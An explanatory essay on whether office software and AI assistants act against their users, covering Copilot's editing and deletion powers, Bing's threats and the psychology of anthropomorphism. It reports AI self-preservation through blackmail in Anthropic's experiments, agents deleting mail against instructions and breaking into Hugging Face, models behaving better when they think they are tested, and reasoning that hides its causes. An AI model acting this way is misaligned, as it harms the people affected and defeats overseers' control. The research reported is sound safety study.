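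A maker that uses its control badly is usually pursuing its own interests, such as avoiding a lawsuit. It may oppose and harm its customers, but it rarely has a reason to wish them ill, because it wants them to keep buying its products. The software doesn't need a will of its own to act against its user. The Kindle deleted *Nineteen Eighty-Four* because Amazon's computers sent an instruction, just as it had downloaded the book on their instruction.

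### When the employer is the customer

At work, the employer usually buys the office software, and the employer's administrators decide which features to turn on and who may see the records the program keeps. This often helps the user too, for instance when an administrator restores a file she deleted. But the software's maker has a commercial reason to please the employer, who may want to watch the user.

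Microsoft's Productivity Score, a feature of its office suite, gave an organisation's managers and administrators figures on how staff used the suite. These included the number of days in the past four weeks on which a named person had sent email, used chat or worked in shared documents. In November 2020 the privacy researcher Wolfie Christl argued that the feature turned the suite into a tool for workplace surveillance. On 1 December Microsoft announced that it would remove individual names and report these measures only for the organisation as a whole. It also said it would present the score more clearly as a measure of how an organisation adopts technology, not of how individuals behave.

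The figures were a poor guide to anyone's work. Suppose one employee answers customers' questions with 40 short emails a day, half of them correcting earlier ones, while a colleague settles each question in one phone call. Counting the days on which each of them sent email would make the first look busier. The software would only be counting days, without any opinion of either employee. If a manager treated that count as a measure of their worth and passed over the second employee for promotion, that would be the manager's decision, though the employee might feel that the software had turned against her.

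Microsoft still controlled the feature after employers had bought it, and decided to remove workers' names after outside criticism. A worker may therefore need the maker to limit what her employer can do with the program. She can't rely on the maker to do so, because it can change its mind and the employer pays for the program.

In 2025 Microsoft announced a feature for Teams, its program for meetings and messages, that raised a similar question. When an employee's computer joins the office Wi-Fi, Teams can automatically set her work location to the building she is in. This would help colleagues who want to meet in person, but it would also help managers check who had come to the office, and many news reports concentrated on that use. Microsoft said the feature would be off by default, that each organisation's administrators would decide whether to enable it, and that employees would have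 to opt in.

An opt-in requirement protects an employee less than it protects a customer. A person at home can refuse to share her location with a shopping app and lose only a discount. An employee whose colleagues have all agreed may have to explain to her manager why she hasn't, and she may suspect that the explanation will count against her. If she agrees for that reason, the program has her consent on record but still acts for her employer. The same code could serve her well under a manager who uses it to book the right number of desks.

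### Bryson on who is responsible

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson has argued since the 1990s that people are worrying about the wrong thing when they fear machines turning evil. In her view, robots and AI systems are artefacts that people build, own and choose goals for, so the people and companies who make those choices remain responsible for what the systems do. She helped write principles for robotics, published in Britain in 2011, which include the rule that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

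Her reasons are partly practical. Punishing a machine would achieve nothing, because its makers could design it not to suffer from the punishment or remove the part that did. Blaming it would also help the people behind it avoid responsibility. In 2017 she and two law professors opposed a suggestion from the European Parliament that some AI systems might one day have their own legal status. They argued that a company can be a legal person only because a court can hold the people inside it to account. An AI system with that status would have nobody inside, and its owners could use it as a shell to avoid their debts.

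The Melissa virus fits well with Bryson's principle that responsibility belongs to people. The court sentenced Smith, and nobody proposed to prosecute Word. But other people's choices also mattered. Microsoft had let a document's macros change security settings and send mail, and thousands of users opened an attachment they might have left alone. Bryson's principle is correct, but it doesn't say how to divide responsibility among these people. Most of us would give Smith nearly all the blame because he alone meant the virus to spread.

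The Kindle deletions are simpler still, since one company made the decision, carried it out and apologised. With the Productivity Score, Microsoft chose what to count and each employer would have chosen what to do with the result, so either could blame the other. A manager who dismissed someone over a low score might say he had no choice given the figures, as the Post Office did with Horizon's false shortfalls. Bryson's view is most useful against this excuse, because it means the person who decided to rely on the number has to answer for that decision.

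Responsibility for the Word worm is harder to trace. A criminal who used it would be the first person to blame, but an investigator might never find him. By the fourth or fifth document, the file that did the damage would have come from an innocent colleague, and the original might be long gone. Måløy suggested that documents written with AI should carry a record of their sources and of the model's edits. TechRadar notes that this wouldn't prevent an attack but would make it traceable afterwards. The record would therefore help to meet Bryson's condition that people can find out who is responsible, which is otherwise only a goal.

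Bryson has compared robots to novels, which contain what their authors put in them. The comparison suits Copilot less well than AutoCorrect, whose authors wrote every row of its list. Nobody at Microsoft decided that Copilot should follow a stranger's instructions in somebody else's document, and the company tried more than once to stop it from doing so. If people are responsible only for the behaviour they chose, nobody at Microsoft is responsible for that behaviour.

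Her view holds if responsibility also covers the decision to release a system whose behaviour its makers can't fully predict. Microsoft chose to connect a language model to its customers' files and to keep selling it while the weakness remained unfixed. We hold a dog's owner responsible for letting it off the lead, even though he doesn't choose whom it bites. How much responsibility Microsoft should bear would depend on what it knew, what precautions it could have taken and what it told its customers. It could not claim to be unaware of the weakness after Måløy's first report in March.

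## AI assistants inside office software

Microsoft released Copilot before it could fully predict what the assistant would do. How much this matters to the user depends on what the assistant can access. AutoCorrect changes one word at a time, whereas an assistant can search a user's files, rewrite her report and, since November 2026, delete records she keeps with another company.

### From a request to an edited document

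Suppose a sales manager has a six-page report open in Word and asks the assistant to add September's figures and cut the report to four pages. Assistants differ in detail, but most go through these steps:

1. The software around the language model puts together one long text. It contains the manager's request, the maker's standing instructions, some or all of the report, and a list of tools that the model may use.
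2. The manager didn't attach the September figures, so the software searches the files and mail that she has permission to open. It adds the passages that look relevant to the long text.
3. The model writes a plan, such as adding a row to the sales table, removing the appendix and checking the length.
4. The model writes a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and gives the details, for example "insert row" with the table's number and the figures. Ordinary code reads the call, checks the manager's permissions and changes the report. The model itself only produces text.
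5. The software adds the outcome to the long text, perhaps a message that the report still runs to five pages. The model then writes another tool call or a message that it has finished.

Steps 4 and 5 can repeat many times for one request.

Microsoft (2025) told administrators that Copilot's Agent Mode, which makes multi-step edits in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, would draw on web data and on files the user refers to. According to Microsoft's *Release Notes*, since April 2026 Copilot Chat has also been able to run calculations on files found in a search, even if the user never attached them. Copilot in Excel gained a "Plan mode" the same month (*What's New in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). For agents that organisations build on Copilot, the platform "dynamically reasons over available actions" and picks the right tool for what the user wants, according to Microsoft's *Declarative agents with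 Actions available in GCC High and DoD* (2026).

Mistakes can enter at any step. The search may return last September's figures, or the plan may call for removing an appendix that the company's lawyers insist on. The check in step 5 relies on the message the tool sends back, so if a tool reports that it added a row when it did not, the model will usually carry on as if the row were there.

### What Copilot may change

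Early versions of Copilot could answer questions about a document but were poor at changing it. Microsoft said this was because the models of the time were not powerful enough to command the applications. Copilot can now make multi-step edits directly in the open file. This feature arrived in April 2026 and is the default for Microsoft 365 Copilot and Microsoft 365 Premium subscribers. It is also available on Personal and Family plans. Microsoft said that users must be able to review the changes and keep the ones they want, and called this control "non-negotiable". But it also said it still had to make previews easier and explain more clearly what had changed and why.

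Users seem to like the change. Microsoft reported that over about a month, the share of thumbs-up ratings rose by 21 percent in Word and 65 percent in Excel. It didn't report how often Copilot spoiled a document or how often people undid its edits, which would be more useful to someone worried about damage to her thesis.

Until late 2026, Copilot could read information in other companies' services but not change it. On 9 November, Microsoft's *Turn Copilot insights into action with connector write capabilities* (2026) announced that Copilot Chat and Cowork, the part of Copilot that takes on longer tasks, could now create, update and delete information in those services. In one example, Copilot turns approved rows of an Excel workbook into records in an accounting system. Microsoft promised the same powers "soon" for Copilot inside the Office apps. That month, therefore, the assistant in Word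 could rewrite a user's document, while the one in the chat window could also delete her company's records in other services.

In its release notes of 1 December 2026, Microsoft confirms that these connectors, its name for links to outside services, support "write, update, and delete actions". *Copilot can now edit and delete data in your other apps* (2026), by the security firm Xcelcor, compares the notes with Microsoft's documentation. Microsoft lists several hundred services, including Gmail, Dropbox, Slack and the accounting programs QuickBooks and Xero. Not every connector can write, because that depends on the tools each service's publisher offers, and publishers can change them. Copilot acts through the user's account, so it can delete only what the user could delete. The Melissa macro was also limited to what its user could do, and it still mailed itself to 50 people.

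By default, Copilot shows a card before it creates, changes or deletes anything in an outside service. The card names the tool and lists the details Copilot is about to send. The user can approve the action once or choose "Always allow", which stops the card from appearing for that tool. According to the release notes, each action needs the user's explicit confirmation, but Xcelcor points out that, according to the documentation, "Always allow" turns this requirement off. Xcelcor thought it safer to base plans on the documentation, which seems right because people in a hurry will click "Always allow".

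Suppose a bookkeeper chooses "Always allow" for a tool that deletes duplicate invoices, and Copilot is right about 99 percent of the invoices it deletes. Over 200 deletions, it would remove two valid invoices on average, and the chance that it would remove none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13 percent. If the approval card had appeared before each deletion, she might have caught the mistakes, but she might also have stopped reading the cards after the first twenty.

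An administrator can disable a connector for the whole organisation. Xcelcor found no documented switch that blocks a connector's writing and deleting tools but keeps its reading tools.

Microsoft went further on 17 November with Autopilot, an agent that has its own identity, memory and tools and works without waiting for a prompt. It can watch a team's messages, follow up on emails and chase colleagues for updates, according to the company's announcement, which Releasebot's *Microsoft Copilot Updates & Release Notes* reproduces. Each Autopilot has a named human manager, its actions go into a log under its own name, and administrators can block it. Microsoft first offered it to customers in Frontier, its early-access programme.

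At the launch, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged that the inner logic of AI models is hard to explain and that the models can't control their own actions. He concluded that an agent's powers must be kept separate from its intelligence, as UA.News' *Microsoft makes Office apps available in Copilot* reports, citing Ars Technica. In the five steps, this means the limits belong in the code that carries out tool calls, because the model may not follow a limit that is only written in its instructions.

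Google's rival suite, Workspace, started with a more cautious design. When Google introduced "Help me write" in its Docs word processor in 2023, the model's text appeared in a separate box and entered the document only when the user clicked "Insert". The suites have since grown more alike. In March 2026 Google announced that its assistant, Gemini, could draft a whole document from the user's files, mail and chats, and build a complete spreadsheet from a description. Requiring approval before a change, as "Help me write" did, matters much more when the assistant sends an email or deletes a record in someone else's system than when it rewords a paragraph that the user can restore with Undo.

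### Does the assistant deliberate?

An assistant that has to shorten a report may write that it could cut the appendix, shrink the type or condense the introduction. It may then note that small type would be hard to read and the introduction is already short, and cut the appendix. As written, this has every component of deliberation. The text can also cover far more than the wage bill that the petrol station's rota optimiser compared, such as the reader, the manager and the assistant itself.

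Researchers disagree about whether a model's written reasons determine its choice. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had evidently influenced it, so an honest account of its reasoning would have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in only about 25 percent of these cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 percent. In the remaining cases, the models gave other plausible reasons for their answers.

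Multiple-choice questions may be an unfair test, since a model can often answer them without writing anything down. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that written reasoning is more reliable when a task is too hard to do without it. A model that has to work out a long calculation or a complicated plan in text can't easily leave out the important parts. By this argument, the reasoning behind a plan to reorganise 300 files should reveal more than the reasoning behind a choice between two synonyms.

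There is also disagreement about whether the text reflects lasting goals. The goal of cutting the report to four pages comes from the manager's request and ends when she starts a new conversation. Training gives a model more durable tendencies, such as being helpful and finishing what it starts, but the same model can behave quite differently under a different instruction. A grudge against a particular user would have to last longer than one request, and an agent with a memory, like Autopilot, could at least store one. Searle would not have called any of this deliberation, on the grounds that none of it is conscious, but the assistant would still have deleted the appendix.

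### The confidential emails

Organisations can label an email "Confidential" and set rules that keep labelled mail away from Copilot. On 21 January 2026, Microsoft detected that Copilot's chat feature was summarising such emails anyway if they were in a user's Drafts or Sent Items folder. The company attributed this behaviour, which looks like prying, to an error in its code and began to roll out a fix in early February, according to Computing's *Microsoft Copilot bug led to confidential emails being summarised*.

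Microsoft told ITPro, in *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*, that the bug "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". It said its access controls had stayed intact but conceded that Copilot was supposed to exclude protected content. According to a fuller version of the statement in Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*, Microsoft had sent a corrected configuration to business customers worldwide.

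The statement makes sense for a personnel manager who drafts a redundancy letter, labels it confidential and then asks Copilot what she worked on this week. Copilot summarises the letter for her and nobody else learns anything, although colleagues might if she pastes the summary into a team message without reading it closely. The sent folder could also hold other people's words, because replies usually quote the messages they answer. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* made this point about whole threads.

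The fault was an ordinary software failure in a filter, not in the language model. The filter should have removed labelled mail before the model read it, but it didn't, and the model summarised what it received. The fault affected some folders and not others, and Copilot showed the results to the user whose mail it was. A spy would have targeted the inbox, where other people's secrets arrive, but the inbox was apparently unaffected.

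### Deleted mail and files

In February 2026 an AI agent deleted a user's mail after she had told it to wait. Summer Yue, whose job at Meta was to study how to make AI systems do what people intend, had connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her inbox. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer and is not part of any office suite, but managing mail is ordinary office work. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved, but it started deleting messages. She used her phone to tell it to stop, but it kept going until she ran to the computer and shut the agent down.

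She said the cause was probably a technical limit on how much text a model can take in at once. When a task exceeds this limit, the software replaces the earlier text with a summary, which can omit something important. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small practice inbox. Her real inbox was much larger, and she believed that her instruction to wait was lost when the software condensed the conversation. This was her own diagnosis, supported by the screenshots she posted, and it doesn't fully explain why the agent also disobeyed her later messages.

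The agent's choice of messages to delete suggests that it did not mean to hurt her. It chose messages older than a certain date and left out those on her list of mail to keep. Someone who wanted to hurt her would have started with that list. The agent did oppose her in the sense that matters here, because for several minutes it tried to empty her inbox against her stated wishes. It was pursuing a version of the goal she had given it, without the condition she had attached.

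Her case shows why a limit written in a prompt is less reliable than one enforced by code. One of the prompts that Microsoft suggests for its connectors asks Copilot to outline a marketing campaign and ends with "Don't create it yet." That instruction is only text, and a summary could omit it. The approval card is code, so it appears even if the instruction has been lost. But if the user has chosen "Always allow" for the tool that creates campaigns, the card won't appear, and the instruction is the only safeguard left.

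In July 2025, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's Gemini CLI, an assistant that works through typed commands, to move some files into a new folder. According to his reconstruction, the command to create the folder failed, but the assistant went on as though it had succeeded. On Windows, a command to move a file to a folder that doesn't exist can instead rename the file to the folder's name. If the assistant moves "budget", "letter" and "notes" to a missing folder called "archive", then "budget" is renamed "archive", "letter" overwrites it, and "notes" overwrites that, leaving only the contents of "notes".

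When the assistant could not find the files, it told Gupta, "I have failed you completely and catastrophically." This statement did nothing to recover the files, though it sounds like remorse and is easy to read as proof of an inner life. A single command to list the folder's contents before moving anything would have prevented the loss.

### Bing's threats

Unlike those two assistants, Bing's chatbot said unfriendly things, and it remains the best-known case of a Microsoft product threatening its users. Microsoft opened a preview of the chatbot, built on a language model from OpenAI, on 7 February 2023. Within days it was arguing with people about what year it was. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he should leave his wife.

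Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, had published the confidential instructions that Microsoft gave the chatbot. When he asked what it knew about him, it searched the web, found his posts and called him a threat to its security. It also told him, "my rules are more important than not harming you". The exchange clearly illustrates the fear that software could turn on its user, because the program had identified a particular person, had something like a reason to resent him, and said it might put its own interests above his safety.

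But the chatbot could not have carried out any threat. It could search the web and write replies, but it couldn't send email or access anyone's files. It also kept no memory of von Hagen between conversations. Its apparent grudge came from looking up his name, and would not have arisen if the search had failed, so there is little sign that the chatbot had a lasting disposition to act against him.

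Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and on 17 February it limited users to five exchanges per conversation. The worst replies became much rarer. A system that continues text is likely to produce a hostile reply after twenty exchanges of mounting hostility. Shortening conversations is therefore a sensible remedy, though it would be a strange one if the hostility came from a settled hatred.

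Microsoft has since replaced the Bing chatbot's model and name, but the important difference in 2026 is that an office assistant can send emails itself.

### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic tested what a model might do with that ability in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025). The model managed email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge and had instructions to advance American industrial competitiveness. While reading the company's mail, it learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair. It also learned that he planned to wipe the model at five o'clock that afternoon and replace it with a system that had a different goal. The model could write out its reasoning in private and then email anyone at the company.

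The researchers ran the scenario 100 times for each model and counted how often it used the affair to threaten Johnson:

| Model | Rate of blackmail |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% |

The researchers tested 16 models from several companies and did not tell any of them to blackmail anyone. The models' private reasoning often included a statement that blackmail was unethical, followed by an argument that the situation left no better choice. When the researchers removed both the planned replacement and the conflict of goals, blackmail almost disappeared, which suggests that the models were responding to their situation and not just to the discovery of a secret. A direct instruction not to use personal information as leverage reduced the rate of blackmail considerably but did not eliminate it.

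This case comes closest to HAL of any in this section. The model found out about a threat to itself, represented its own future, compared its options and acted through the company's mail. Its motive also resembles HAL's. In an earlier demonstration with a different Claude model, the threat to Johnson ended, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential." The model treated Johnson as an obstacle, using the prospect of embarrassment as leverage and offering to leave him alone if he let it continue. This is a frightening kind of opposition, but it doesn't suggest hatred, because a model that hated Johnson would have had no reason to offer him a way out.

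The usual objection is that the researchers contrived the scenario. They put the affair, the deadline and the power to send emails together in a short set of messages, and left the model few promising ways to protect its goal. Real inboxes contain thousands of dull messages, and real employees can appeal to a manager or wait. Someone who reads about an affair and a deadline on the first page of a detective story expects them to matter later, and a model that has read many such stories may respond in the same way. Lynch and colleagues accepted much of this, saying that they had deliberately limited the options and knew of no such behaviour in real use.

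In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute criticised research on scheming AI more broadly, comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had relied too much on striking anecdotes and too readily seen human abilities in their animals. Summerfield and colleagues asked for proper controls and more care with words such as "scheming". The blackmail study is stronger evidence than an anecdote because it included 100 runs per model and versions of the scenario without the threat. But it is better evidence of what models can do than of how often they would do it.

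Rarity is also less reassuring when a product has many users. If one user in a million gave an assistant a comparable motive and opportunity in a year, there would still be 30 such situations across Copilot's 30 million paid seats.

In one variant, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was being tested or in real use. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. A model's stated belief is not certain evidence of what drives its behavior, as the experiment with the professor's hints showed. But if the stated beliefs here are accurate, tests may make models look better behaved than they are.

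Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) reported that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had resorted to blackmail in this test. That is a large improvement on 96 percent, but it covers one company's models and a scenario that had become famous. Anthropic also found that training a model on situations very similar to the test could suppress the blackmail without much improving its behaviour in different situations. A score of zero is therefore weaker evidence about how a model would treat an executive in a real company, with a different secret and no five o'clock deadline, than about how it behaves in the test.

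### Are the models acting out stories?

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has asked whether models in experiments like these are acting out stories they were trained on. The enormous amount of text used to train a language model includes stories about HAL and similar fictional machines, along with years of online discussion about machines that resist being switched off. A model given the role of an AI about to be replaced may produce the blackmail because such stories tend to go that way. On this account, the model is playing a part and doesn't want to survive.

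Anthropic's later work gives this idea some support. The company came to believe that the blackmail originated mainly in internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on preserving itself. It also found that models blackmailed less often after training on stories about AIs that behave well and documents describing the character it wanted Claude to have. If stories can reduce the behaviour, it is plausible that other stories helped cause it. In the variant about testing, however, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed more when it thought the situation was real, and one might expect the reverse from a model that was only playing a part. But Anthropic had also trained it to behave well in tests, so this is only weak evidence against Mitchell's explanation.

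Whether a chatbot means to deceive or is only playing a character matters very little to the person it harms. In *Role play with large language models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argued that we should describe chatbots as playing characters, but they didn't think this made the chatbots safe. Someone tricked into sending money has lost it either way. If Johnson had been real, his marriage would have been in just as much trouble. An office assistant playing HAL can do real harm because it has access to the company's mail.

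How to prevent the next case depends on whether the model is following a familiar plot or pursuing a lasting aim of its own. If it is following a plot, changing the stories it is trained on or removing the cues from its instructions may be enough. A model with a lasting aim would look for another way to reach it once those cues were gone, so it would need limits it cannot argue with, such as a block on sending mail without approval. Since nobody can yet reliably tell which kind of model they have, such limits are worth imposing in both cases, and they add only a few clicks for the user.

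### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This was the most serious unauthorised action of the year, though it involved no office program. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

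METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test scored them. They damaged Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test, because it happened to have something relevant to their task. They apparently did not wish the company any harm. The agents also cooperated and found ways around barriers. An office assistant has a narrower set of tools than an agent built to test hacking, but the people it works for also give it tasks, measure whether it finishes them and would rather not approve every step.

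## Why people see ill will in office software

People describe programs as spiteful even when they are far simpler than the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which apparently wished the company no harm. Psychologists have studied this habit for decades, but mostly as part of the broader question of whether people attribute minds to machines.

### How common the fear is

Pollsters ask people how they feel about AI in general, but they seem not to have asked whether people fear that a word processor or other office program will turn against them. In a YouGov (2026) survey of 1,099 American adults, 47 percent said they were concerned about advances in AI and 23 percent said they were scared. In the same survey, 64 percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. People can be scared of losing their jobs to AI without believing that it bears them ill will, so the 23 percent figure doesn't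 show how many people fear hostile software. Most people also don't think of fictional machines first when they think of AI. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 29 percent of American adults named chatbots as the first technology that AI brings to mind, and only 8 percent named robots or science fiction.

A survey about politeness to AI comes closer to measuring this fear. In December 2024 the publisher Future asked 510 Americans and 518 Britons whether they were polite to AI. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports that 67 percent of the Americans who used AI were polite to it, and 18 percent of those gave a possible AI uprising as their reason. That is about 12 percent of American users, and the British figures give the same result. Since only about half of the people surveyed used AI, about 6 percent of everyone surveyed gave this reason. Some of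 them may have been joking, and the published results don't separate them from people who were worried.

Talker Research, a polling company, found that 39 percent of 2,000 Americans think our past behaviour toward AI will one day be taken into account "somehow". Someone who agrees might be imagining a vengeful robot, or only a company that keeps records of what its customers type.

Swearing at machines is much more common than either belief. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports that 79 percent of people scold their computer when it fails to do what they want, and 73 percent curse it. It cites *Let's talk* (Luczak, Rötting and Schmidt, 2003), a study of why people talk to technical devices. Williams, in *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT*, reports a survey by the chatbot company Tidio in which most people had sworn at a chatbot at least once.

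People also swear at doors they have walked into, so swearing at a computer is poor evidence that someone believes it has ill will. Luczak and colleagues treated talking to devices as a way of coping with stress, and found that people were generally less unfriendly to devices they saw as helpers or friends than to those they saw only as tools. A user who is rude to a computer may therefore believe that it can't be offended.

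### What happens when a machine misbehaves

Anthropomorphism means attributing human mental states to something that is not human. Waytz and colleagues suspected that people do this partly to make sense of things they can't predict. They asked 49 students how often their computer or its software gave them trouble and how much it seemed to have "a mind of its own". Students who reported more trouble tended to see more of a mind in their computer, with a correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. When another 63 students rated how much their computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires, the correlation with trouble was 0.34.

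The average mark among the 49 students was about 35 millimetres along the line, less than a third of the way toward "definitely". The correlation could also exist because students with frequent problems owned older machines or knew less about them. The researchers therefore ran experiments in which they controlled how a machine seemed to behave.

In one experiment, 32 people read descriptions of 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock on wheels. Some read that the owner could program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of her when she pressed the snooze button. Others read only that it would do one or the other. The researchers also asked questions about minds, and told everyone to take these questions literally. In another experiment, 55 visitors to a Chicago museum put ten yes-or-no questions to what they believed was the operating system of a robot called Asimo. The answers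 were in fact random. Some visitors got half yes and half no, while others got mostly yes or mostly no. In a third experiment, 63 people watched videos of a robot doing housework, and the researchers paid some of them a dollar each time they correctly predicted what it would do next.

| Experiment | Average rating of mind in the comparison group | Average rating when people had more need to make sense of the machine | Scale |
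|---|---|---|---|
| Gadgets | 1.69 (predictable) | 2.02 (unpredictable) | 1 to 7 |
| Asimo's answers | 1.57 (mostly yes), 1.26 (mostly no) | 1.87 (evenly mixed) | 1 to 5 |
| Robot on video | 1.65 (no payment) | 2.20 (paid to predict) | 1 to 7 |

Ratings rose in all three experiments, although the gap between Asimo's mixed answers and its mostly-yes answers was small enough to be due to chance. Every average stayed near the bottom of its scale. For example, 2.02 on a scale from 1 to 7 is only about a sixth of the way up. Unpredictability made people slightly less firm in denying that gadgets have minds, but few can have come to believe that they do.

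The researchers also scanned the brains of 23 volunteers. Part of the prefrontal cortex that people use when thinking about other people's minds was more active when the volunteers judged unpredictable gadgets. Waytz and colleagues took this as a sign that talk of a machine's mind may be more than a metaphor. They acknowledged that the same region also does other things, such as process rewards, and tried to rule those out by checking which other regions were active with it. But it would be hard to distinguish belief from make-believe with this kind of scan, because someone following the plot of *Electric Dreams* also has to think about what Edgar wants, even though she knows he doesn't exist.

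Seeing a mind in a machine seems to bring some relief. In a final experiment, 42 people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, an alarm clock and some moving shapes. They were told to treat two of these as if they had human minds and to describe the other two objectively. They felt they understood the humanised ones better and could better predict what they would do. This feeling can be wrong, as when a user decides that AutoCorrect wants to annoy her.

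None of these experiments measured malice. Two older ones that Waytz and colleagues describe come closer. Morewedge found that people were more likely to see an intentional agent behind bad or unexpected events. Barrett and Johnson gave only some people control over a set of moving marbles, and those without control more often described the marbles as acting on purpose. A crash that destroys an afternoon's work is bad, unexpected and out of the user's control. If people look for an agent behind such a loss, they will probably imagine an unfriendly one.

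People's own stories fit this pattern. *People's self-reported encounters of Perceiving Mind in Artificial Intelligence* collected accounts and let each participant choose what kind of experience to describe. In one survey, 63 of 159 people chose a time when an AI did something unexpected or surprising, more than chose a time when it showed planning, memory or control over something they wanted. They may have chosen surprises partly because these are easier to remember.

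### Three causes of anthropomorphism

In 2007 Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that three things explain much of why people anthropomorphise some objects more than others:

- **Knowledge.** People know more about human minds than about most other things, so they reason from that knowledge when something unfamiliar looks, moves or talks like a person.
- **The need for company.** Lonely people are more likely to see minds in pets and gadgets.
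- **The need to understand and control.** People want to predict what will happen around them, and a motive is a quick explanation.

In a later article, Waytz, Epley and Cacioppo gave "fickle computers" as an example, alongside wrathful gods and selfish genes. Office software can involve all three causes. Suppose an accountant is alone in the office at eleven at night, finishing a return due at midnight. The spreadsheet freezes, then shows a message beginning with "Sorry". The message uses the language people use with each other, she has nobody else to talk to, and she badly needs to know what the program will do next. In a week when the program works, she might never think about its mind. In an article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, Epley described the same change in a driver whose car won't start: "then you give it a mind. You get angry at it."

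The theory predicts when people will see a mind better than it predicts what sort of mind they will see. A lonely person who talks to a gadget is usually looking for a friend. To explain why people sometimes see an enemy instead, we have to add something like Morewedge's finding about bad events.

### Are people polite to computers?

In the early 1990s Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University found that students were polite to desktop computers. Each student read 20 facts about American culture on a computer and then took a test of 12 questions. The program told every student that 8 answers were right and praised its own teaching. Some students then rated the computer's performance on the same machine, while others rated it on an identical machine in the next room. The average rating was 5.6 out of 10 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, as if the students did not want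 to criticise the computer directly.

Nass and his colleague Byron Reeves concluded that everyone responds socially to computers, whatever their age or experience. They argued that human brains evolved when only living things behaved socially, and that thirty years of computers would not change that. They thought this response was automatic, unlike anthropomorphism, which they took to be a conscious belief.

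*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the original procedure with 132 people in the Netherlands (average age 22.7). CASA stands for "Computers Are Social Actors", Nass's theory. The average rating was 5.7 on both machines. The original effect was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment, but it came from only about ten students in each group. A rough calculation from Heyselaar's figures suggests that any politeness effect in the new experiment was probably smaller than a third of a standard deviation.

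Heyselaar's explanation is that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. Students in the early 1990s used computers mainly for email and word processing, so a computer that commented on their answers was a novelty. She also mentioned other possibilities, including that the participants assumed the two computers shared their data over the internet and so were polite on both. Her title implies that the effect once existed, but a result from groups of ten might have been partly luck.

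*Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, supports the idea of a real change. It reports no effect in people aged 18 to 29 but an effect in older people, particularly those aged 43 to 51, who are roughly the same generation as Nass's students. But comparing age groups can't show whether the older people are polite because of their age or because of the computers they grew up with.

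Heyselaar's result is compatible with the finding that people see minds in faulty computers, because the experiments measured different things. Her participants used a computer that worked properly, so they had no reason to wonder about its intentions. A student who feels no need to spare a computer's feelings could still say it has a mind of its own when it loses her essay. The failed replication counts against the claim that everybody automatically treats every computer as a person. If people's reactions depend on how familiar the machine is, the first office workers to use AI assistants may be more inclined to see minds in them than later workers will be.

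Many people are polite to chatbots. KnowTechie reports a 2025 YouGov survey of more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, in which 43 percent said they regularly wrote "please" or "thank you" to AI tools and 17 percent said they never did. Some of this must be habit, since people who write requests to colleagues all day are unlikely to rephrase them for a machine.

### How many people think chatbots are conscious

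*What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023, one in five American adults believed some AI was already sentient, meaning able to have feelings. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) gives a similar figure from another representative sample, but adds that people generally attribute much less sentience to AI than to living things.

Other results are higher. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* describes a study in which most American participants attributed at least some conscious experience to language models, and those who knew AI systems better attributed more. The gap may come partly from the questions. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* used a scale from 1, for "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100. Someone who answers 5 on such a scale has attributed a little consciousness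 to the chatbot, but is nearly sure it has none. Sampling also matters. Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2026) found in *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* that people recruited through Prolific, a website for research volunteers, gave substantially different answers about AI from a nationally representative sample.

How much of a mind people see in software also depends on the kind of product. Users of Replika, a chatbot sold as a companion, rated its sentience 5.43 on average, while ChatGPT users rated ChatGPT's 2.14, according to *Digital Companionship* (2025). Replika's design may not explain the whole gap, because people may choose Replika when they are already inclined to see a mind in it. An assistant in a word processor is probably closer to ChatGPT.

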